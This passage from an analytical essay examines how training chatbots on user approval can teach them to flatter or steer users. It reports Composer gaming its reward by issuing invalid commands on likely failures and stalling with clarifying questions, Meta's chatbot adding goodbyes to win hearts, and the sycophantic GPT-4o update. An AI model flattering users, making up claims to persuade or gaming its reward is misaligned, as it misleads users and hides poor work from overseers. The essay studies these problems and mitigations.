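The reward model therefore made the open models about a third more persuasive and the proprietary ones about 6% more. The proprietary models showed no gain in the first test and a gain of 0.80 points in the second. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies to the same message were more alike than the open models' replies, which would leave the reward model less to choose from and so be another case of the coverage problem. Training the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no significant effect on persuasion.

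The researchers used 56,283 conversations and may have needed far fewer. They don't report how the gain changed with the amount of data. They call their result a likely lower bound, because each set of candidates followed a single persuasion strategy, so the reward model could not choose between strategies.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating would reveal less about whether a user's opinion had changed than the data Hackenburg and colleagues collected. They measured every participant's opinion before and after the conversation on a 100-point scale, and a rating records neither opinion. If users rated one conversation in a thousand, a developer would also need 56 million conversations to collect the same number of labels.

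A simple instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence worked about as well as all that data, adding 2.29 points compared with telling the model only to be as persuasive as possible. The reward model seems to have learned a similar strategy without that instruction, since the open models made about one more factual claim per conversation when it selected their replies.

With the reward model, the share of accurate claims also fell by 2.2 percentage points. Falsehood itself doesn't seem to have persuaded people, because telling a model to make things up produced more false claims without a significant change in persuasion. Nobody had rewarded inaccuracy, but a model pushed to produce more evidence apparently made more of it up or got more of it wrong.

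Ordinary training by a developer may matter more than either method. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, although the two were probably about the same size. The newer version's claims were also accurate 12.5 percentage points less often. OpenAI has not published enough about the later training to show what caused these changes.

### How much is left after a month

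Hackenburg and colleagues followed up one month later and found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Few studies of feeds or chatbots check whether effects last. This follow-up is the closest the experiment comes to measuring what people think when the system is absent.

How much repeated persuasion could achieve depends on whether the effect keeps fading after that month. Suppose someone has one such conversation every month, and each initially moves them by the same amount. If each effect shrinks to 40% of its size every month, the total never exceeds 1.7 times the initial effect of one conversation. If each effect shrinks to 40% in the first month and then stays there, the total after 12 conversations is 5.4 times that initial effect. A single follow-up isn't enough to distinguish these cases. Both calculations assume that the twelfth conversation works as well as the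 first, which seems generous.

The effects may be weaker outside the experiment, because the participants were paid and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political discussions with a chatbot. But newer models might have stronger effects, since none of the models tested was newer than spring 2025. Among the open models, which had all received the same further training, a tenfold increase in the computing power used for pretraining was associated with a 1.8-point increase in persuasion.

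### Chatbots that agree

Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots argued for a position the researchers assigned, while a chatbot trained on approval is more likely to support whatever the user already thinks. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of such support in three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models (*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*). Some participants talked with a chatbot that validated their views, and others with one that challenged them.

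Brief conversations with the agreeable chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. People enjoyed the agreeable chatbots more and preferred to use them. They saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. The added certainty matches the experiments on personal conflicts, in which a flattering model left people surer that they were right.

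The researchers then separated the effects of an agreeable chatbot's one-sided facts from those of its validation. The one-sided facts made opinions more extreme and certain, while the validation made the conversation enjoyable. Training on thumbs-ups would therefore directly favor validation, but one-sided facts would spread only if they also raised approval or tended to appear in the same answers as validation. They are quite likely to appear together, since a model that tells a user they are right will often go on to explain why.

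Naveed and Fain's null result on changed opinions is consistent with this, because someone who goes from favoring a policy to favoring it strongly has not switched sides.

### From changed minds to thumbs-ups

To compare these results with the approval gaps that an optimizer can detect, suppose that satisfaction follows a bell curve and that users click thumbs-up when it exceeds a fixed threshold, which 60% of them do at first. A strategy then shifts everyone's satisfaction by some fraction of a standard deviation. The table shows the new approval rate and how many ratings of each strategy it takes to detect the change, by the same formula as before:

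| Shift in standard deviations | Comparable result | New approval rate | Ratings per strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Rotation's effect on ratings of the liberal comics | 71% | 290 |
| 0.1 | The persuasion reward model's effect on the open models, if opinions have a standard deviation of about 25 points | 64% | 2,500 |
| 0.02 | A full standard deviation among 2% of users | 60.8% | 63,000 |

None of these numbers is high for a large chatbot. With a million ratings split equally between two strategies, an optimizer could detect a shift in satisfaction of about 0.007 standard deviations. That is one-seventeenth of the average change in opinion that the study of like-minded sources could rule out. An optimizer could therefore train on an effect too small for a careful experiment with 23,000 people to detect.

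But the comparison holds only if the change appears in the ratings. The comics experiment measured ratings, so its result applies directly. The feed experiments and the persuasion study measured opinions, and people can change their minds about a policy without liking the chatbot any better. Some may like it less. If only a tenth of a 0.1 standard deviation shift in opinion carries through to satisfaction ratings, the optimizer needs about 250,000 ratings of each strategy instead of 2,500, because the number needed grows with the square of the reduction. Anchoring avoids this loss because it changes the rating itself.

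## Production systems that learn from user signals

Several companies have trained live products on what their users click, and a few have published how much data they used, how fast they retrained and what went wrong. They measured clicks, return visits and working code, but none reported whether the training changed what users believe or want. These cases are therefore better evidence of how quickly an optimizer learns from real users than of how much it learns about steering them.

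### Hearts at Meta

Meta has published the most detail. Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs as the signal for training its chatbot, partly because people who gave hearts tended to come back. New users whose rate of giving hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. Giving hearts may not cause people to return, since those who give them may have been going to return anyway.

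The reward model trained on these hearts scored a message with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time. Its scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts when those versions were tested live. But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it gave low scores to justified refusals because people rarely give a heart to a refusal. Filtering unsafe examples out of the training data barely helped.

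The researchers had worried that a reward model would learn less from single labels than from pairs of answers. On a public dataset, using single labels lowered accuracy by 3%, and the gap shrank with more data.

They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot. One round of training took 256 high-end graphics processors one to two days. All three versions used a helpfulness reward with a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward with a weight of 0.3, and only the weight on predicted hearts differed:

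| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate among live users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise increased the chatbot's hearts from about 1,000 per million messages to about 1,280. The 9.7% rise amounts to 97 extra hearts per million, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 18.7%. That calculation treats every prompt as independent, although some people probably sent several. The smaller gain might not be statistically significant in a test that accounted for this, but the larger one almost certainly would be.

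Han and colleagues write that their training maintained helpfulness and safety, but this somewhat overstates their results. Unsafe answers rose by about an eighth in both versions trained on hearts, and the helpfulness score fell by 16% at the higher weight. The score has no natural unit, so it is hard to say how much of that drop a user would notice.

Most visibly, answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length stayed about the same. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The warmer tone may be what people looking for company want, or it may be flattery.

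The version with the highest weight also learned to say goodbye too often. When a user typed gibberish, it wished them a fantastic day and said "bye", then did the same after the next line of gibberish. Users often give a heart to the message that closes a conversation, so messages with "bye" in them were twice as likely as average to have one. The reward model learned this correlation, and the chatbot began ending conversations when users hadn't asked it to. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

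The goodbyes, an easily noticed exploit, can't explain much of the 28% improvement. Even if adding "bye" to an answer doubled its chance of a heart, raising the share of answers with a "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. Nearly all of the improvement must have come from something else, most likely the change in tone, which is hard to classify as serving users or steering them.

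### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added another, based on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs from ChatGPT. It also changed the use of memory and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

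Changes that seem harmless individually can have this effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.10 lower than a candid one, while the thumbs reward scores it 0.05 higher. If the thumbs reward has 60% of the total weight, the flattering answer scores 0.01 lower overall, and training makes flattery rarer. At 70%, it scores 0.005 higher, and training makes flattery more common. A developer who increased the weight in small steps would see nothing alarming until the flattering answer began to score higher overall.

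Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give a simpler explanation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that OpenAI's teams found they had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's longer list of causes is safer to rely on. Separating the causes would require a model trained on everything except the new thumbs signal, and OpenAI has not described one.

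OpenAI has not said how many ratings it used, but it probably had plenty. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, reports 500 million weekly users. If each user received ten answers a week and rated one in a thousand, OpenAI would collect five million ratings a week, more than a thousand times the number needed to detect the five-point gap between flattery and candor.

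User signals also affected the decision to release the update. OpenAI had built many candidates and tested a handful on some of its users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return daily when using it. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company released HH based on the user test results, and later called this the wrong decision.

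*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such release decisions work like a step of reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1. The company proposes a change, checks whether it improves retention, and keeps it only if it does. This is a much cruder way to learn than training on individual ratings. Picking the best of eight candidates provides at most three bits, so five such releases provide at most 15, and the company can choose only among versions its engineers built. But these decisions can favor whatever brings people back the next day, which a thumbs-up on a single answer doesn't record.

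Once everyone had the update, many users complained publicly. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, two days after the rollout finished, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The complaints led OpenAI to reverse, within days, an update that thumbs ratings and return rates had supported.

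The rollback corrected only the extreme version, though. The company made a late-March version called GG the default again, even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the last couple of updates, which included GG, as too sycophantic. GG had caused no comparable backlash, so users apparently put up with flattery until it became ridiculous.

### What OpenAI has disclosed since

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said the company had changed how it used feedback, without giving details, and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It also said the company still tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful enough to come back to. Two months later, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and circulated a goal of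 raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

That model was GPT-5. According to its system card, the technical description published with it, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training (quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*). By OpenAI's own measurements, which PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* summarized in October 2026, sycophantic answers in targeted tests fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. OpenAI's early data from real use showed a drop of 69% among free users and 75% among subscribers.

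OpenAI trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026. A version of the same policy in OpenAI's help center adds that if someone who has opted out clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company may still train on the entire conversation. OpenAI can therefore use a rating together with all the clues in the user's earlier messages, but it doesn't disclose in the policy how much weight it now gives such ratings.

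The effects of a reward can spread beyond the behavior it was meant to encourage. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why ChatGPT began to use goblins and gremlins so often in its metaphors. OpenAI had designed a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality, and the reward unintentionally favored answers that mentioned such creatures. The personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times as high as in other responses.

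The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, where it grew by nearly the same proportion during training. Some of the model's goblin-filled answers later became training examples for other models. OpenAI noticed the habit in November 2025 and retired the personality in March 2026. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it had the habit too.

OpenAI designed the reward in this case rather than deriving it from user ratings, but the result is still relevant to steering. Williams and colleagues' simulated chatbot mostly limited its harmful behavior to the 2% of users who rewarded it. The goblin case suggests that a large commercial model may confine such habits less reliably. Steering would then be easier to notice, but it would also affect users who had never rewarded it. An unduly confident tone would also be harder to detect than goblins,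 which can be found with a word search.

### Accepted code at Cursor

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, retrains much more often. As a programmer types, its Tab model suggests the next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company trains the model on acceptances and rejections.

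In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75 × *p* − 0.25 × (1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore gains from a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

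Cursor uses a policy-gradient method, which needs on-policy data, meaning reactions to suggestions from the version of the model being trained. Cursor therefore has to release each updated version before it can collect more data. Releasing a version and gathering the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours, or 25 to 33 million requests at a rate of 400 million a day. Cursor doesn't report how many requests lead to a visible suggestion, but if one in ten did, each step would have about three million labels. Meta needed 100 million messages to get 100,000 hearts, because leaving a heart takes effort, whereas programmers react to a code suggestion just by continuing to work.

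The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the total number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, which interrupts users less and looks like a clear case of serving them.

GitHub's results with a similar product suggest that this kind of gain doesn't require training directly on users. GitHub also trains its edit-suggestion model with reinforcement learning, but a large AI model grades the suggestions. GitHub uses users' reactions only at the end, when it tests promising candidates on a small share of live traffic. Its November 2025 release showed users 24.5% fewer suggestions and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate. These figures are close to Cursor's, although the two companies started from different models. GitHub took far longer than Cursor, trying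 nearly 30 candidates over the summer without finding one good enough to replace the May version.

### Composer's five-hour loop

Cursor's Composer is an agent, a model that carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. It learns mainly in simulated programming environments, and *A technical report on Composer 2* (Rush) describes how closely the main training imitates the real product. A simulation can reproduce a computer fairly well, but its user is much harder to imitate. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) explains that in March 2026 Cursor was therefore also training Composer on live use.

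In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version of the model, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights and runs tests. If the tests show no serious decline, Cursor releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours. The signal is noisy even with fresh data, so each update needs a large batch.

The measured gains on Composer 1.5 were modest. Its edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

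Composer also found two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. The first involved invalid commands, such as a malformed request to read a file. Cursor initially threw out examples that contained them, so Composer learned to issue one on tasks where it was likely to fail, and the failure never counted. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid commands as failures.

In the other exploit, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the quality of its edits, so code it didn't write could not lower its score. This exploit was harder to recognize because clarifying questions are often a good idea. The reward did not discourage asking too many, and the share of responses with edits kept falling. Cursor noticed the decline through its monitoring and changed the reward.

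### Do real users expose exploits?

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users strengthens a model's incentive to cheat but also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users want working software and don't accept software that only appears to work. If the reward captures what users want, raising it produces a better model, and each exploit shows where the reward went wrong, as a bug report would.

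This argument is reasonable for code. How the model describes a program doesn't affect whether it crashes. An edit that stays in a codebase has often passed tests or a colleague's review, so the signal includes evidence from outside the conversation. Many programmers report problems within the hour, so Cursor can also connect a complaint with the version that caused it.

Even here, though, both exploits raised Composer's reward while real people were using it, so users' reactions didn't stop them through the reward. Engineers stopped them because they could see something outside the reward, such as the number of edits, and had a clear idea of what it should look like.

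Changed beliefs are much harder to check. If a chatbot talks someone into feeling certain about quitting their job, no error message alerts them. They like the advice and send fewer dissatisfied replies, so the reward rises and nobody reports a problem. The requirement that the reward capture what users want also becomes harder to interpret, because training has changed what they want. The rated Claude conversations showed this pattern, as users who had come to hold distorted beliefs gave above-average approval.

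Frequent releases also make gradual changes easy to miss. If each version were 0.1% worse than the last at, say, mentioning drawbacks, comparing neighboring versions would almost never detect the decline. At one version every five hours, the decline over a month's 144 versions would total about 13%.

### Companion apps

Companion apps sell conversation, so they can't check a reply the way a coding tool can check whether a program crashes. Chai, an app for chatting with invented characters, is one of the earliest published examples of a companion app training on its users' behavior. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) inferred labels automatically from how users behaved and trained a reward model to predict them. The chatbot then generated several replies and discarded those with low scores. In tests on groups of 10,000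 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer, and retention rose by more than 30%. The underlying model, GPT-J, had only 6 billion parameters and was weak even for its time.

Chai's method rewarded replies that kept people talking, and conversations got longer. Meta instead rewarded hearts, which people often leave at the end of a conversation, and its chatbot tried to say goodbye. Both results came from the choice of signal, without either company having to decide how much its users should talk.

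Some users depended on AI companions before this kind of training was common. In 2020, OpenAI supplied the language model behind Replika, an app for creating AI friends. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that many users fell in love with theirs. When Replika began to charge for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to cope with depression and suicidal thoughts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't describe how Replika trained its chatbot, so their account shows how attached users can become, but not whether an optimizer learned to cause that attachment.

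Attachment can also affect later feedback. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. By October, Altman had promised that ChatGPT could be a friend again, and users could choose among personalities. These users may have always wanted a warm chatbot, or months with GPT-4o may have led them to want one. In either case, training on their ratings after the switch would have pushed the model back toward GPT-4o's manner.

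OpenAI found signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million of the 800 million it had at the time. That is enough people for an optimizer to learn which responses this group in particular rewards.

### From months to the next message

These systems differ enormously in how soon a user's reaction can change what the model does:

| System | What it learns from | Time between versions |
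|---|---|---|
| GitHub's edit suggestions | An AI grader, with user acceptance deciding releases | Three updates in 2025 |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Several rewards, including thumbs, with user tests before release | Five major updates in just under a year |
| Meta's chatbot | Hearts, helpfulness and safety | One to two days of training, plus time to collect hearts and run tests |
| Composer | Users' responses to its work | About five hours |
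| Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | 1.5 to 2 hours |
| Per-user memory | What the user has said before | None needed; the next conversation can already differ |

If training only imitates approved answers, a strategy that users approve 80% of the time takes 16 rounds to grow from 1% to half of all answers when competing with one they approve 60% of the time. Sixteen rounds take less than a day and a half at Tab's pace, a little over three days at Composer's, and about three years at the pace of the GPT-4o updates.

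Infrequent releases offer much less protection than those three years suggest. A single release can contain thousands of training steps, and one aggressive round can move a model as far as many mild ones. Han and colleagues' version with the highest weight on hearts came from about 10,000 steps. The April 2025 update changed ChatGPT's manner in a single release. A slow schedule mainly limits how often a company can collect reactions to its latest version, and those reactions are also how the company learns that the reward model has been overrating something.

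A fast loop corrects such errors sooner, but it also favors signals that arrive quickly. If someone regrets a decision three weeks after a chatbot encouraged it, a chatbot updated on Composer's schedule would have gone through about 100 new versions by then. Cursor expects its own feedback to become slower as agents take on longer tasks and users return only every few hours, but also clearer, because users will be judging a finished result.

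Per-user memory doesn't change the model's weights. The system stores information from earlier conversations and gives it to the model along with the next message. In its review of the April update, OpenAI said memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. GitHub is exploring suggestions that adapt to each developer, becoming bolder or more restrained depending on what the developer accepts, dismisses or ignores. Cursor is looking at versions of Composer for particular organizations.

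A system can also combine memory with training. Learning from one person's ratings is slow, but a model can learn from everyone's ratings that people who dislike hedging approve of firm verdicts. If a new user mentions that they hate hedging and the system stores the remark, the model can give them a firm verdict when they later ask whether to quit their job, even if they have never rated an answer.

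## What slows or blocks the learning of steering

A developer can make steering harder to learn by changing the ratings, the training objective, what the model knows about its users, or the conditions for releasing a new version. All of these changes can also make it harder for the model to learn to serve people, and that drawback matters as much as their effect on steering.

### Ratings from people who know the outcome

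A user who clicks thumbs-up on the day they decide to quit their job is rating how they expect the decision to turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that expectation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose in *RLHS* collecting the rating after the user has seen the outcome.

Real consequences take time to appear and can do harm, so Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation uses simulated ones. A simulated user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, and a language model generates the result. The evaluator rates the conversation only after that. The generated result may be wrong, but the developer can keep the conversation out of that model's input so that the chatbot can't get a better rating by making the outcome look better than it is.

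The researchers tried this with chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shop, the chatbot could see the features of three products and the customer had to ask about them. They trained one version of Llama-3-8B on ratings given right after the conversation and another on ratings given with some knowledge of the outcome. Then 200 people, half with each version, shopped for an item with an assigned requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution:

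| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned items | 64% | 23% |

A purchase that missed the requirement scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product scored 1. The two chatbots' immediate ratings differ by only 0.05. If that difference is real, detecting it would take about 6,200 ratings of each chatbot, and the result would favor the worse one. With hindsight ratings, about 25 per chatbot are enough to identify the better one.

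Simulated hindsight suits shopping because anyone can check a screen's resolution, but no simulator can reliably predict how quitting a job will turn out. Hindsight also helps only when people recognize the harm. In Sharma and colleagues' data, Claude users who had come to hold distorted beliefs still gave above-average approval.

Waiting for clear evidence also leaves less to learn from. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied small models that retrained every night on the day's apparent successes. A second model read each simulated user's reaction and decided which attempts had succeeded. In shopping tasks, where users knew whether they had the right item, one version of the second model counted polite thanks as approval, and three of five runs collapsed. A stricter version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of five runs stayed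 close to the results of training on true outcomes, but by day 60 performance had fallen to the level of models that judged their own work, because the examples, though still accurate, were too few.

In another set of tasks, customers saw the conversation but not the database that showed whether the agent had done the job. The reader interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which customers had thanked the agent. Interpreting the ratings better couldn't provide information that the customers didn't have.

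Surveys and interviews ask people directly what they want. In an exploratory analysis in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), ranking tweets by users' stated preferences produced less angry and less partisan timelines than ranking by engagement. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), feeds based on interviews with users contained over a third less disliked content than the baseline and matched 61% of participants' own pairwise rankings, compared with 48%.

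Kleinberg and colleagues note that surveys produce orders of magnitude less data than observed behavior, and suggest using them as a check. If changes that raise engagement tend to lower survey scores, the platform should rely less on engagement. Platforms can also train models to predict survey answers. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that several platforms found at least one such model whose predictions correlated with long-term retention, though this depended on how the question was worded. But if a chatbot has changed someone's opinion, their survey answers will probably reflect the changed opinion too.

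### Removing the reward for changing the user

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, change what the system tries to maximize. An answer can raise its rating directly or by first changing the user:

```
Answer ──────────────────────────► Rating
   │                                  ▲
   └───✕───► User's beliefs ──────────┘
             and preferences
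```

A path-specific objective cuts the link marked ✕. Training scores each answer by estimating how the user would have rated it if their beliefs and preferences had developed as they would have after some default answer. In the job example, suppose users persuaded by the certainty answer approve of it 80% of the time, but would have approved only 55% of the time if it had not persuaded them. Its score is then 55%, below the candid answer's 60%, so it becomes rarer. The flattering answer keeps its 65% if it only appeals to a wish that users already had, so this objective does not reduce that kind of steering.

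The model can still respond to changes it had no incentive to cause. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person blocks the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent learns to push the person into the river. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long way round, but uses the short path if the person has already fallen in.

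The researchers also used Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where population-based training had made readers' interests change faster. They protected readers' interests but let the recommender build loyalty through good recommendations. Interests drifted more slowly, accuracy stayed about the same, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping, the remedy Krueger and colleagues had proposed, reduced drift at first but eventually increased it.

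Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated readers grew fonder of whatever they saw. Removing the incentive to steer users therefore makes a system safe only if unintended changes are mostly harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability and consider it hard to prove. If users slightly prefer confident answers at first and come to like them much more, such answers could spread even without that incentive.

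Applying the method to a real chatbot would be difficult. The developer would have to estimate what each user believes and what they would have believed after a different answer. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify these effects. The developer must also choose which beliefs to protect. If the objective protects all of them, it gives an answer no credit for approval earned by telling a user about their three-month notice period. The preference-shift penalty that Carroll and colleagues tested on simulated users has a similar drawback, since it also discourages harmless changes.

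### Limiting drift from the starting model

A KL penalty requires no judgment about beliefs, but it also slows useful learning. In the job example, β must be at most about 3.5 to keep training from more than doubling the odds of certainty against candor. At that setting, training increases the odds of a useful new habit that raises approval by five points by only 19%.

Shapira and colleagues derive a more selective correction. It penalizes answers that agree with a user's false belief, by just enough to keep such agreement from becoming more common than in the starting model. The resulting policy is the closest to ordinary RLHF of all those that meet this condition. In their tests, reward models favored agreement on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts in which a user suggested or defended a wrong answer, so most prompts would need little or no correction.

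Applying the same formula to certainty in the job example gives a penalty of about 0.18 and these shares:

| Strategy | Before training | β = 10, with penalty | β = 30, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 70% | 60% | 37% |
| Mildly flattering | 25% | 35% | 58% |
| Talks the user into certainty | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The penalty holds certainty at 5%, but flattery gains much of the share that certainty would otherwise have had. This kind of correction applies only to behavior its detector recognizes. Shapira and colleagues warn that agreement can be implicit or take the form of selective framing, and that training may exploit the detector's mistakes. They proved their result but did not test the minimal penalty in a full training run.

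### Hiding who the user is

The invented strategy that works on only 2% of users adds 0.4 points to average approval, but only if the model can identify those users. A developer could therefore make the strategy harder to learn by withholding stored memories and profiles from the model.

Useful personalization depends on the same information as targeted steering. Suppose half of users prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, and everyone approves of their preferred length 80% of the time and the other length 60%. A model that knows each user's preference gets 80% approval, and one that doesn't gets 70%. Hiding the preference would lower approval by ten points, while the targeted steering raised it by only 0.4, so a company that tracks approval has little reason to hide such information from the model.

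Williams and colleagues describe personalization and backdoors, which are hidden triggers for harmful behavior, as closely related. Both make a model respond differently to a particular kind of user. Removing remarks about loneliness or dependence but keeping harmless settings could still leave a trigger in place, since their simulated users' liking for red shows that a harmless detail can become one. Their model could also pick up subtle clues from the conversation itself within two messages. Hiding user details does not prevent strategies that work on most people.

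Having someone other than the user rate the answer might reduce the reward for agreeing with the user. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own questions make models more sycophantic than independent raters do, because people who ask a question may hold the misconception in it. But an independent rater knows less about what the user needed.

### Tests that can stop a release

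A company can also train as usual and hold back versions that fail a test. *CharacterFlywheel* describes such a process for Meta's character chatbots. A new version must pass automated evaluation and a red-team review, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior. In week-long live tests, the team compares the new version with the current one, typically sending about 10% of traffic to each.

The reward-model win rate measures how often a reward model prefers a new version's answers to the old one's. For one version of the chatbot, V12, it was 70.7% on user conversations but only 43.7% on internal ones. In the live test, V12 hardly changed how many people used the chatbot, and those who did engaged 2.9% less. The team now treats win rates above 65% as a warning and aims for 60%.

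This limit can catch a version that exploits the reward model's mistakes, but it doesn't prevent steady drift. If eight versions in a row each beat the previous one 60% of the time, the last would beat the starting version about 96% of the time, under the usual model for paired comparisons. The team also measures the KL penalty from a moving average of the initial and later versions, rather than from a fixed starting point. The main response metrics include length, emojis, preachiness and needless refusals, but none measures changes in users' beliefs. If a version increased engagement by steering people, that would count as a success in the live test.

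Longer tests would leave more time for regret to appear, but they would delay improvements. The team deployed eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025. If it had run three-month live tests one after another, it could have tested only three.

Tests of the model's behavior are much faster because they don't need users. A developer can ask the same question with two different user descriptions and compare the answers. If the model pushes for certainty in 60% of answers to users who seem dependent and 10% of answers to others, about ten conversations of each kind are enough to detect the difference. Checking 1,000 possible clues, with a stricter threshold to limit false alarms, would take about 64,000 generated conversations.

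These tests can fail if the developer leaves out the clue that matters, or if the grader doesn't recognize subtle steering. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest inspecting answers to the kinds of conversation used in training. The developer has those conversations, but outside evaluators usually don't. Developers also need to act on bad test results even when user numbers are good. OpenAI had internal doubts about its April 2025 update but went with the good user numbers.

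### Why detection takes more people than learning

Tests of the model's answers can't show whether people's beliefs change. To find that out, researchers have to ask people. For a difference between two averages, the convention used earlier for ratings gives:

people per group = 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ shift)²

If a new version shifts everyone's opinion by 2 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25, detecting the shift takes about 2,450 people per group. If it shifts only 2% of users by that much, the average moves by 0.04 points, and the number rises to about 6.1 million:

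| Share of sampled people who shift by 2 points | Average shift | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 points | 2,450 |
| 20% | 0.4 points | 61,000 |
| 2% | 0.04 points | 6.1 million |

Questioning people before and after they use the chatbot would cut the required sample size by about four-fifths if their two answers had a correlation of 0.9. A random sample would still need more than a million people per group.

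An optimizer can learn from a comparable effect with far less data than the random survey, which needs 12 million people. A shift of 2 points is 0.08 standard deviations. If satisfaction among the 2% rises by that much, their approval goes from 60% to about 63%. If a clue identifies these users, the optimizer can detect the rise from about 4,000 of their ratings for each strategy, which means collecting about 400,000 ratings from all users.

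A developer can use the same clues to choose whom to survey. It could run the old and new models on the same stored conversations, find the users for whom the two models' answers differ most, and randomly assign those users to one of the models. Even if only one in five of them is susceptible, the survey needs 61,000 people per group instead of 6.1 million.

### Which influence is illegitimate?

A developer who learns from a survey that people's preferences have changed still doesn't know whether the change was bad. In the 2024 paper that introduced Alice and her diet, Carroll and colleagues examine which version of a person should judge what an AI does.

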